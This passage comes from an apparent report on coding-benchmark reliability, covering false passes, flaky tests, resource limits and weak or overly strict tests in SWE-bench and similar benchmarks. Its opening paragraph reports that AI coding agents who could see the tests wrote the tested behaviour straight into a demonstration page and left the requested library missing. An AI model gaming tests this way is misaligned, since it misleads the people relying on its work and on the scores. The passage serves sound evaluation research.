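But the agents often did not build everything they had been asked to. The tests operate a demonstration page that is supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 attempts with access, the agent wrote some of the tested behaviour directly into that page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. One attempt passed 221 tests with no library. Ma and colleagues disabled the unused parts to confirm that they did nothing, and the scores stayed the same. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each attempt without access, but none with access.

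The comparison is flawed because agents without access never built a demonstration page, so they had nowhere to put the misplaced code, and Ma and colleagues had to connect each library to a page for grading. Still, all six attempts without access produced a working, if incomplete, library. The comparison also covers a single task with few attempts, and the two agents differed. Claude kept the library in use in four of its six attempts with access, while GPT-5.5 did so only in the attempt where it ignored the tests.

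The grading tests only check how the page behaves, so they would have missed the absent library even if the agents had been unable to see the tests. This gap mattered because the agents could run the tests and worked towards passing them. A benchmark that shows its tests therefore needs a separate check that the solver built what the task asked for. Ma and colleagues, for example, inspected the library's code.

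## What does it show that the reference solution passes its own tests?

When a reference solution passes its benchmark's tests, this shows that at least one program can satisfy them in the environment the benchmark's makers built, on the day they ran it. It doesn't show that the tests check what the task description specifies, or that the reference is correct. It is also weak evidence that a different correct program would pass, or that the same program would pass next month on another machine.

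Running the check costs very little. In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran the reference solutions for DeepSWE, a newly released benchmark with 113 tasks, on one rented machine in under an hour and for less than a dollar. Four solutions failed their own tests, and failed again when Kim ran each one alone. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were flaky or the environment had changed since the makers built it. The June notes for version 1.1 of DeepSWE (2026) mention fixes for changed dependencies and the removal of some flaky tests, but don't name the tasks.

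A reference solution can also fail because the checking setup is broken. On Kim's first attempt, all 113 reference solutions failed because the rented machine lacked a plugin that the grading software needs to start its sandbox. Kim suspected the setup because 113 separate defects were very unlikely. Four failures look much more like real defects, but a missing component that only four tasks need would produce the same result.

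### A program that does nothing should fail

A reference solution would pass its tests even if they accepted every program. A negative control checks for this by running a program that does nothing useful and confirming that the tests reject it. In repository tasks, the fail-to-pass requirement already ensures that the unchanged code fails. For tasks that ask for a single function, someone has to write the useless program, which can be an empty function or one that returns a fixed value.

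Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) applied both versions to CoderEval's 460 tasks in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They were studying how well language models judge code and needed reliable test results as a standard.

| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in CoderEval | 230 | 230 |
| Reference fails its tests | 20 | 39 |
| Empty function passes | 9 | 0 |
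| Dummy return value passes | 17 | 1 |
| Tasks left | 184 | 190 |

Crupi and colleagues dropped 86 tasks, nearly a fifth of CoderEval. The 59 reference solutions that failed are surprising because Yu and colleagues had kept a function only if it passed its project's original tests on their platform. Crupi and colleagues don't give a cause. The tests that CoderEval's lead author added by hand might be wrong, or something in the environment might have changed.

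The other 27 tasks have working references, so a positive check alone would have kept them. A Java function that must return a value won't compile with an empty body, so the empty version can pass only where the function returns nothing. Dummies such as `return null` and `return 0` cover the functions that return a value. If the only test of a search function looks for an item that isn't there, `return null` passes. In 26 of the 210 Java tasks with a working reference, or one in eight, a function that did nothing received full credit.

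*Improving Code Generation via Small Language Model-as-a-judge* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), a later study by three of the same researchers, ran the negative controls on 544 HumanEval and MBPP tasks translated into Java. No empty or dummy function passed the tests. Tests that such functions can pass seem less common for exercises written for a benchmark, with example answers in mind, than for functions from real projects, which come with whatever tests the developers happened to write.

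Tests can pass both controls and still accept incorrect code. The single test in the median task rejects an empty function and one that returns 0, but it accepts the faulty median function.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) went further and applied the controls to every individual test. The benchmark gives a model a finished program, such as the database SQLite, and its documentation, but not its source code. The model must write a new program that behaves the same way. An agent wrote most of the tests by running the original program and recording its output. Many early tests were weak. One ran a program with `--help` and checked only that it exited without an error, so a program that printed nothing could pass. Another checked for an asterisk anywhere in the output.

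A dummy program passed 18.5% of a task's tests on average. Yang and colleagues then wrote a script that flags weak checks, and they had the agent revise its tests using the script's warnings and the results from the original program and the dummy. The dummy's pass rate fell to 3.7%. They then discarded every test that the dummy still passed and every test that the original program did not pass consistently. Four models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the tests written with this feedback than on the earlier tests, though their ranking stayed the same. Weak checks therefore accounted for a good part of the models' earlier scores.

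This rule cannot apply to each individual test in SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, because pass-to-pass tests are supposed to pass on the unchanged code. It can apply only to the whole set of tests, and a single fail-to-pass test is enough to satisfy it.

### When the reference and the tests share a mistake

Tests that a language model derives from a reference can repeat the reference's bugs, as in RepoST. The same can happen when developers write both the code and the tests. SWE-Bench Pro has such a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The developers had added two operators, "is one of" and "is not one of", and by mistake made the second behave like the first. One of their tests checks whether 3 "is not one of" [5, 3.14159, 4]. Since 3 isn't in the list, the answer should be true, but the test expects false. The developers later fixed the bug, but the benchmark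 uses the tests from before the fix.

The reference passes because it contains the same bug. Running the tests on an empty patch would not reveal the problem either, because code without the new operator fails whether the expected answer is right or wrong. A model that implements the operator correctly fails the task, while one that repeats the developers' mistake can pass.

Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the original program, bugs included, as the specification. The model can run that program to check its behaviour, so the test is fair. But a pass shows only that the new program behaves like the old one on the tested inputs, not that this behaviour is desirable.

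A reference solution can also pass the tests when the task description asks for something else. In version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a command line, one task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different system. Version 2.1 fixed this by using PostgreSQL throughout (Terminal-Bench, 2026).

Running code cannot reveal a mismatch between a task's description and its tests unless someone already knows the right behaviour, so somebody has to read the two side by side. Sun, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *SCICODEPILE* for part of their benchmark of 200 scientific programming tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex had written the tests from each task's description and reference solution, and the team had kept only tasks whose reference passed. Two reviewers then examined 40 randomly chosen tasks. All 40 ran,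 and in 34 the tests matched the description and covered it fully. The other six had gaps, such as a missing edge case or a check that was too lenient. The reviewers agreed on 38 of the 40.

About one in seven of the sampled tasks that had passed the reference check had weak tests. With a sample of 40, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 29%. Sun and colleagues call the gaps minor because adding or tightening a few assertions would close them, but any of them could let a wrong program pass. A few of the tasks also needed small repairs to their stand-ins for outside libraries, such as adding a missing import, even though the filter was supposed to have confirmed that everything ran.

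### Flaky tests and verdicts that change

Benchmark makers usually look for flaky tests by running the reference solution several times on their own machines. Crupi, Tufano and Bavota found flaky tests this way and dropped three tasks from CoderEval's Java set and three from the translated exercises.

Repeated runs in one environment can miss many flaky tests. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) took 137 tests that a large earlier study had identified as flaky and reran them on different hardware. Running each test 100 times exposed 49, and a second detection method brought the total to 62. Of the remaining 75, 61 gave the same result in all 100 runs. If a benchmark's makers had used that hardware, they would have kept those 61 tests as reliable, and some of their users would then have seen random failures.

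*How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's code often lacks the information needed to tell whether the test is flaky, because that depends on where it runs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) reran tests under different configurations and found 28 that failed when the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) changed. Benchmarks deal with this cause of flakiness by shipping each task in a container, a package that holds a fixed operating system and libraries. The hardware and the contents of websites that the tests contact can still vary.

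In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) regraded old submissions to measure how often verdicts change. The submissions came from 1,929 recorded results on SWE-bench Verified from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and uses benchmark scores to choose between versions of itself. They ran each submission six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of one. In 23 cases (1.2%), all six runs contradicted the recorded verdict. Seven of these disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Another 16 verdicts (0.8%) changed when they rebuilt the containers.

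These numbers are small, and they didn't change which version of the agent came out best. But the same team found more disagreement on SWE-Bench Pro. Nine of 112 patches that the official evaluation had rejected passed every time they were run. Eleven of 292 accepted patches did not pass all three runs in a setup that imitated the original one, even though the reference solutions for their tasks did. Ding and colleagues did not establish the causes. The imitated setup may have caused some of the 11 failures, since it had no network access and supplied missing libraries from a local copy.

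### Environments that fit only the reference

Software that a task downloads can change after the benchmark is released, which is known as dependency drift. Terminal-Bench 2.0 shipped prebuilt containers to prevent this, but its tasks could still use the internet. By version 2.1, outside dependencies had changed for nine of the 89 tasks. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, describes the audit behind version 2.1, which found defects of all kinds in 28 tasks. The paper treats a benchmark as software that needs maintenance, with automated checks that run again after release. These checks can detect when a reference solution that passed at publication stops passing.

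Cutting off the network prevents drift, but it can break tasks that need to download something. Ding and colleagues ran 120 SWE-Bench Pro tasks offline, using a setting in the official grading software. They called a task valid if the reference passed all three of its runs and an empty patch failed all three of its runs. Both conditions held for 113 tasks. Of the other seven, four used more memory than the container allowed, two had references that failed even with their libraries supplied, and one failed only because it could not download a library.

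Storing in the container every library that the reference needs lets the reference pass, but a correct solution that uses a different library or version may fail. To test this, Ding and colleagues picked 11 tasks in the programming language Go whose reference changes the project's list of libraries. With the network off, 8 of the 11 references failed. When the container stored the libraries that the references needed, all 11 passed.

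They then tested 15 patches from various models that the official evaluation had accepted on these tasks. Six failed every run with the store, but all six passed once the researchers added the libraries those patches used. On one Flipt task, patches from three models had each added a version of a library for comparing version numbers that was missing from the reference's environment. Testing only the reference solutions would have given a perfect result and missed these failures.

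The 11 tasks came from a group that the researchers chose because the problem was likely to occur there, so six out of 15 can't be used to estimate how common it is. In the main sample, turning off the network could have affected 59 accepted Go patches. All 59 still passed, but with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%.

### Time and memory limits

A reference can also pass or fail depending on how much computing power the grader provides. The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 included eight tasks whose limits were so tight that at least one valid solution, either the reference or one from a leading model, could not finish reliably. Sometimes a task cannot run at all on the evaluator's systems. The research organisation Epoch AI points out that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems.

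In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), Anthropic measured the effect of these limits by running Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. Scores with the least and the most resources differed by six percentage points, which can be more than the gap between the top models on a leaderboard.

That gap has two causes. Up to about three times the resources a task specifies, the extra resources mainly prevent false fails caused by crashes unrelated to the quality of the code. Tripling the limits cut the rate of infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, while scores rose by no more than chance would explain. Beyond that point, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), a summary of the study, the extra resources help agents solve tasks they could not solve before. An agent with plenty of memory can install large libraries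 or run heavy computations that a tighter limit would rule out, so very generous limits make the benchmark easier.

This seems to conflict with Ding and colleagues' finding that the best version of the agent stayed the same when they cut the processor allowance to a sixteenth. That is probably because they only regraded finished patches, whereas Anthropic's limits applied while the agents were working, when a crash can end an attempt before there is anything to grade. The studies also used different benchmarks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that checking the reference solution under the grading limits isn't enough. The limits also have to suit an agent that is exploring, building and testing, which can take far more resources than running a finished solution.

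Terminal-Bench has since adopted Anthropic's method. For version 4.0, its makers ran the tasks with far more resources than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit. The version number also indicates how a change affects old scores. New resource limits require agents to attempt the tasks again, a corrected test requires only regrading the old attempts, and a fix for a flaky reference solution leaves the scores unchanged.

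### References that are supposed to be faster

Benchmarks for speeding up code depend even more on the machine, because a reference solution has to pass the correctness tests and also run faster than the old code. Timings vary from run to run even on one machine, so benchmark makers repeat their measurements and require a minimum speedup.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether the performance gains from reference patches hold up. They ran all 740 reference patches from three performance-optimization benchmarks on four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors that Google introduced between 2019 and 2025. All four types had the same number of virtual processors and amount of memory. They ran three rounds on each type, so each patch was tested 12 times.

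They then applied each benchmark's original rule for admitting tasks. GSO generally requires the reference to run at least 1.2 times as fast as the old code on each selected test. SWE-Perf requires a gain of more than 5% that a statistical test supports. SWE-fficiency requires the time saved to exceed twice the standard deviation of the new code's running times.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usable result in all 12 runs | Faster than old code in all 12 | Met the original rule in all 12 | Median change in running time |
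|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 98 | 91 | 39 | −54.20% |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 138 | 48 | 11 | −0.03% |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 498 | 470 | 411 | −56.04% |

Nearly all the patches still ran. Six did not, for reasons such as missing libraries, a missing data file and code that used an instruction some processors lack. The larger problem is that many reference patches no longer qualified as improvements, although each had met its benchmark's rule when the makers built the task.

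SWE-Perf did worst by far, with 11 of 140 references meeting the rule every time. Its timings varied less between runs than those of the other benchmarks, with a typical spread of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for GSO and 2.4 for SWE-fficiency. But its references barely changed the running time, so a small shift was enough to turn a gain into a loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because SWE-Perf times a project's existing unit tests, which may spend little time in the code that the reference improved. The other two benchmarks use workloads designed to show a difference in speed.

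The median of −0.03% makes SWE-Perf look slightly worse than it is, because its scoring counts only the gain that the statistical test supports, while the other medians are plain changes in running time. But even in a plain comparison, only 48 of the 140 reference solutions ran faster than the old code in every run.

GSO's figure of 39 out of 102 is less alarming than it looks, because the reference was faster every time in 91 tasks and the median reference cut the running time by more than half. Most tasks that failed the original rule did so because at least one selected test fell below the required speedup in at least one of 12 runs. A task that meets the rule in 95% of runs would pass 12 independent runs only about 54% of the time. Those references are real improvements, but if a benchmark requires a fixed speedup on every test, the same patch may pass on one machine and fail on another.

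## How often do wrong programs pass?

Researchers who have looked for false passes report that anywhere from 2% to 60% of passing programs were wrong. The rate depends on the benchmark, how thoroughly the researchers searched, and how they treated behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. For repository tasks, the better-supported estimates range from about 10% to 25%.

### What a pass could guarantee at best

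Suppose that a program gives a wrong answer on a share p of the inputs it will meet in real use. If a tester draws n of those inputs at random and checks every result correctly, the chance that none of them exposes a fault is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that n clean results leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a program passes n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10 tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%. After three tests, the number in a typical MBPP task, it could be 63%. Showing that a program fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

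Benchmark tests don't provide even this modest guarantee, because people choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random, which can make the tests weaker or stronger. If half of the lists in real use have an even length and two different middle values, 10 random lists would miss the faulty median function only about once in 1,000 tries, while a developer who tests only odd-length lists will never catch it. But a developer who thinks to test the empty list can find a fault in one test that random inputs might take thousands of tests to reach.

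The formula also describes how often a single program fails. The studies below instead measure the share of passing programs that are wrong in some way that matters.

### Plausible patches and correct ones

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem before language models wrote much code. Their systems try many changes to a faulty program until it passes the tests. Researchers call a patch that passes the tests "plausible", and reserve "correct" for one that makes the program do what it should.

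In 2015, Qi and colleagues re-ran patches that earlier repair systems had reported as successes. Some failed the tests they were supposed to pass, and others passed but broke the program, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) recount in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*. In one setup, the patched PHP interpreter was used to help judge its own tests. Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality, according to Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* Deleting code is an easy way to stop a crash, and the patch will then pass a test that checks only for the crash. Wang and colleagues also cite another 2015 study, in which researchers judged 84 plausible patches by hand and found only 11 correct.

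These rates may not apply to current benchmarks. The repair systems could run the tests and kept searching until a patch passed, whereas a model working on a SWE-bench task is not given the grading tests. But a model's patch may still pass while handling only the most obvious case, because that is the case developers are most likely to test.

*Decided or Open?* (2026) concludes that if leaderboards count every patch as solved unless someone has refuted it, each score is a best case that further valid refutations can only lower.

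### More inputs for short programs

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), DeepMind's paper on its system for programming contests, reports a manual check for false passes. For each of several datasets, Li and colleagues took 50 problems that a model had solved and examined one passing solution to each. They judged 60% of the solutions to be wrong in APPS and 30% in HumanEval. In their own dataset, CodeContests, the rate was 62% with the original tests. They then made new inputs by altering existing ones, kept those on which 30 known correct solutions gave the same output, and dropped problems that still had too few tests. The rate fell to 4%. The model had up to a million attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass, so the rates for a single attempt would probably be lower.

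Liu and colleagues automated the search for HumanEval with a system called EvalPlus, which works as follows:

1. ChatGPT receives the reference solution and some existing inputs, and writes about 30 new inputs aimed at difficult cases.
2. A script makes about 1,000 more by small changes that keep the type of data. It adds 1 to a number, for instance, or repeats an item in a list.
3. The script discards inputs that the task doesn't allow. The researchers wrote rules for this by hand for 83 of the 164 tasks, such as that a number must be positive.
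4. The script runs the model's program and the reference solution on every remaining input and compares the results. This comparison is called differential testing.

The new benchmark, HumanEval+, has 764 tests per task on average, about 80 times as many as the original. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, which means 20 of its 145 passing programs were wrong. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests now scored above it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the old ranking had partly measured which wrong programs happened to pass a small number of tests.

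One of ChatGPT's false passes came from a task that asks for the elements two lists have in common, in sorted order. Its program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a Python type that doesn't preserve order. The set happened to come out sorted on the original inputs, but not on [6, 8, 1].

Like RepoST, EvalPlus depends on a correct reference solution. Liu and colleagues found faults in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions and rewrote all 164. One faulty solution, meant to check whether a date is valid, rejected the 31st of every month because of missing brackets, and none of the original tests had exposed this.

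Once the reference solution has been repaired and illegal inputs have been filtered out, a different result from a short function is good evidence of an error, because the description usually determines the answer. Contest problems are even better defined, and their organisers design tests to catch wrong solutions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repaired programs that differed from the reference but passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems. A further check rejected four, or 1.9%. The same paper cites another study's figure of 6.5% for LiveCodeBench.

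### Judging repository patches by reading them

Patches to real projects are harder to judge because bug reports rarely specify what the code should do in every case. In *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), three of the researchers independently read 251 passing patches and compared them with the gold patches, then settled their disagreements by discussion. All 251 patches came from SWE-agent running GPT-4.

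They attributed 78 of the passes (31%) to weak tests. They classed 32 of these patches as incorrect and 37 as incomplete, and the other nine changed different files or functions from the gold patch. They set aside another 82 passes because the issue or its comments had revealed the solution. They report that excluding both groups lowers the agent's score on SWE-bench from 12.47% to 3.97%.

That drop overstates the problem of weak tests, because it also excludes copied fixes, which still work. Removing only the 78 patches would leave a score of about 9.1%. The paper also gives a second corrected score of 5.49%. The difference between this and the 3.97% score matches 35 patches that the higher score counts as correct, which SWE-bench's records listed as solved but whose logs did not show that every test had passed.

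More seriously, readers have publicly disputed two of the paper's own examples, and their objections are right. In the first, Django's developers wanted to make an ordered set reversible. The set stores its elements as the keys of a dictionary. The gold patch reverses the dictionary, and the model's patch reverses its keys. The two patches do the same thing, because iterating over a dictionary in Python yields its keys, but Aleithan and colleagues write that they produce entirely different outputs.

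The second example concerns a Django safety check that users should be able to switch off. The paper calls the model's patch incomplete, saying it lacks error handling and a check for a running event loop, the part of a program that schedules asynchronous work. Both were already in the old code, and the model's patch left them in place. They appear as new in the gold patch's list of changes only because that patch indented them.

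If the examples the researchers chose to illustrate their categories are wrong, some of their less clear-cut judgements probably are too. Changing a different file is also weak evidence of an error. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct were written differently from the developers' fix, some of them in a different place. The 31% figure also comes from one agent with one model, so it should not be used as a general rate.

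### Running patches against the reference

Wang and colleagues studied 877 patches that three agents had used to pass tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They looked for behaviour they could demonstrate by running the code.

SWE-bench doesn't run existing tests in files that the pull request left unchanged. The first check ran all of each project's tests, including these, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passed. This count excludes patches that failed only coding-style tests, such as a ban on spaces at the end of a line. One of the 68 changed how Django encodes session data without keeping it compatible with the function that decodes it.

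PatchDiff applies differential testing to patches to find errors that no existing test covers. It traces the project's tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that contain or lead to the changed code. For up to ten of these functions, it gives GPT-4o mini both patches and asks for a test that passes with one and fails with the other. It then runs each test 20 times with each patch and keeps the test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

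That last rule is a loose filter for flaky tests. A test that fails at random in one run out of 20 would pass the filter nearly half the time. This matters less because the researchers examined a sample of the results by hand.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues checked 77 of the 260 against the issue, the project's code and the test results. One author judged the patches and discussed unclear cases with another. They found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were certainly correct, but could not decide on the other 51.

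One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. With a certain setting off, creating a point such as (1, 2) raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skips the check whenever the setting is off, so the library accepts points that do have imaginary coordinates, a case the original tests didn't cover.

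One undecided case involved the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when a user saved certain figures to a file. The agent's patch prevents the crash by dropping the figure's link to the window that displays it. With the reference patch, a reloaded figure still has the link. Neither the agent nor the researchers could tell from the issue which behaviour users should get. Two of the four correct patches differed from the reference patch only on inputs the program was never meant to accept.

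Wang and colleagues extrapolated from the sample to all 877 patches and added those that had failed the existing tests. They estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by about six percentage points. This estimate counts every undecided patch as correct; if all of them were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Half of the 22 wrong patches had passed all of the developers' tests, so running the full test suite is an easy improvement but would still miss many wrong patches.

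### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff writes tests for one patch at a time, while *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) produced tests that could be added to the benchmark and used to grade any patch. GPT-4o picked the files, then the functions and then the lines where a new test belonged, and wrote the test there. The system ran the test on the gold patch and on patches that had passed before. Where the results differed, two of the paper's authors with four years of testing experience read the test and the patches and decided whether the original tests had been too weak.

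A task from seaborn, another plotting library, shows this kind of gap. The task requires a curve-fitting function that handles missing data. The original test removes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch discards the missing x values and the missing y values separately, then stops with an error if the numbers of remaining values differ. It passes the original test because the numbers match, but fails the added test, which removes a single x value.

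Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with weak tests across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 simpler tasks. On the affected tasks, the new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches (16%) that had passed the original tests in Verified, and 170 of 599 (28%) in Lite. These rates apply only to tasks already known to have weak tests, so they can't be compared with PatchDiff's 11%, which is a share of all passing patches.

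The paper's best-known figure, 345 wrong patches, also includes patches that passed because SWE-bench misread their test results. Its parser, the code that extracts these results from a text log, often made mistakes. For one Django test, it recorded the description "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Correcting the parser revealed test failures that SWE-bench had missed. Of the 169 wrong patches in Verified, 77 were found only through this correction, so weak tests explain just over half.

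The corrected results changed the rank of 18 of the 44 entries on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of the 45 on Verified. Most scores changed only slightly. On Verified, the first-place agent lost seven patches and the second-place agent lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

### Why running every line is not enough

A coverage filter would accept this test for the faulty median function:

`def test_median(): median([3, 1, 2]); median([1, 2, 3, 4])`

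The test runs every line of the function and includes a list for which the function returns the wrong answer. It still passes because it contains no assertion, so only a crash could make it fail. A test with a weak assertion, such as one that only checks that the result is a number, has the same problem.

Mutation testing checks whether tests can detect a fault. A script introduces one small error into a correct program, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, the altered program, called a mutant, has "survived".

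In EvalPlus, Liu and colleagues reduced their large test set in several ways, each time keeping the fewest tests that preserved some property of the whole. A set that reached all the same branches lowered GPT-4's score from 88.4% to 86.0%, and a set of about the same size that caught all the same mutants lowered it to 82.9%. The full test set lowered it to 76.2%, so even the tests chosen to catch mutants missed many of the errors that models make. A set that caught all the same wrong programs from other models came much closer to the full set's result, at 78.7%, with two or three more tests per task.

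### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, combine coverage with mutation for repository tasks. The project has the same lead author as UTBoost and uses GPT-5. For each task, the system first tries to reach all the relevant code:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes new tests, including edge cases.
2. GPT-5 reviews those tests and loosens any that depend on details of the gold patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.
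3. A program-slicing tool finds the lines that affect the changed code and those that the changed code affects, within the same function or class.
4. A coverage tool lists the relevant lines that no test has run, and GPT-5 adds tests for them.

The system then looks for wrong patches that these tests would accept. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the gold patch for each task, with instructions to make each one subtly wrong but able to pass the original tests. Language models vote three times on whether a mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. When a wrong mutant passes the tests, GPT-5 writes a new test that the mutant fails and the gold patch passes. When a mutant is equivalent to the gold patch but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test. The vote matched the researchers' labels on 98 of the 100 mutants they labelled by hand.

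One mutant came from a task in Astropy, the astronomy library. The task was to make a file reader ignore letter case, including in the word "NO", which marks a missing value. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No". It runs the same lines as a correct patch, so coverage can't expose it, and the existing tests never used mixed case.

Improving coverage again added little. With the new tests from step 1 alone, 190 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified had at least one previously passing patch that failed. Adding tests for unreached lines raised the number to 198, and adding tests based on mutants raised it to 251.

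Yu and colleagues ran the complete set of tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked entries on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. The second-place agent's score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%, but it took the lead.

All 30 entries changed position, but their original scores were within nine points of each other, so a small difference could move an entry several places. On a separate list of 29 models running the same simple agent, where scores ranged from 8% to 74%, no model moved more than three places. The share of originally passing patches that failed was also similar for strong and weak models on that list, at 22% for Claude 4.5 Opus and 28% for the much older GPT-4o.

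Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 14.6 on Verified. OpenAI also criticised Pro's low-coverage tests in its audit.

### Are the rejected patches really wrong?

Yu and colleagues describe the rejected patches as incorrect, but their main example is open to question. The task, taken from a Django issue, is to pass the PostgreSQL database password to another program through an environment variable. Environment variables have to be text, so the gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches that leave out the conversion pass the original test, which uses the password "secret", but fail a new test that uses a number.

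A Django user who enters a numeric password without quotation marks would run into this fault, so the conversion is useful. But Yu and colleagues don't mention non-text passwords in their summary of the issue. Wang and colleagues might well have classified these patches as "undecided".

The SWE-ABS researchers read through all 500 tasks to check for tests that were too strict, and found 53 tasks with added tests that enforced details of the gold patch. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, the gold patch shortens displayed values to 42 characters. The issue doesn't specify this limit, but an added test required it. The researchers corrected or removed such tests before calculating their results.

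Calling 10.6% a false-negative rate is misleading, because it is the share of tasks (53 of 500) that had an overly strict test. Nobody has measured the actual false-negative rate, which is the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The corrected tasks still account for 501 of the 2,184 rejections (23%), although they make up only 11% of the tasks. Some of the corrected tests may therefore still be too strict, although weak original tests could also be common in those tasks.

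The researchers also sorted 100 of the rejected patches by type of error, classing 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. They had no category for patches that turned out to be correct, so the counts are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how many patches were wrong.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter rule in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training coding agents. During training, a false pass rewards the model for a wrong patch. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged each passing patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. A patch counted as a false pass only if both models called it wrong and a script demonstrated the fault. The script had to give the same output on the old code and the gold patch, but a different output on the patch being judged.

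This rule avoids the dispute about unstated details of the fix. If some behaviour is the same in the old code and the gold patch, the developers evidently left it alone, and a patch that changes it has probably broken something. In a task from pandas, a data-analysis library, such a script showed that a patch ignored an option called `into`. The rule can't detect a patch that leaves part of the bug unfixed, because the old code and the gold patch behave differently there.

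Of 1,854 passing patches, 26.1% met the rule for a false pass. For another 37.3%, the evidence was inconclusive. The patches came from a small model with nine billion parameters, so the rate may not hold for leading models. Two of the researchers reviewed 15 of the false passes without knowing the verdicts. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other 12. If those proportions held for all the patches that met the rule, the false-pass rate would be between 17% and 21%, though 15 cases are too few to rely on.

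The table compares the repository studies. None examines whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch.

| Study | Passing patches | What counted as wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Reviewers faulted it after comparing it with the gold patch | 31%, with disputed examples |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | It failed an existing test, or a reviewer confirmed the fault | 11%, or 31% if every undecided patch is wrong |
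| Yu and colleagues (SWE-ABS) | 11,041, from 30 leaderboard entries | It failed an added test that the gold patch passes | 20% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,854, from one small model | Two language models faulted it and a script showed changed behaviour | 26%, with another 37% undecided |

The studies used different agents and tasks, so part of the spread reflects real differences. Much of the rest comes from how thoroughly the researchers searched for faults. When Yu and colleagues ran UTBoost's added tests on the same 11,041 patches, those tests rejected 105, about 1%, while their own tests rejected 20%. A low rate from a weak search is therefore not evidence that few patches are wrong. A more aggressive search finds more real faults, but also more cases like the numeric password, where the task didn't specify the right behaviour.

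## How often do correct programs fail?

Between 16% and 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified probably have tests that can reject a correct patch. An older estimate of 5% to 10% looks too low. Perhaps one in ten correct patches from the strongest systems fails.

False fails are harder to establish than false passes. One input on which a passing program gives the wrong answer is enough to show that the tests were too weak. But as Aggarwal points out, a failing patch may be wrong, or it may be correct and unfairly rejected. To tell which, someone has to compare the patch with a plain-language description and decide what that description left open.

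### Tests written for one fix

The developers who wrote SWE-bench's grading tests usually wanted to confirm that one particular fix worked. They had no reason to allow for other fixes, because nobody was going to run the tests on them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives this as a main reason that tests from pull requests can be too strict.

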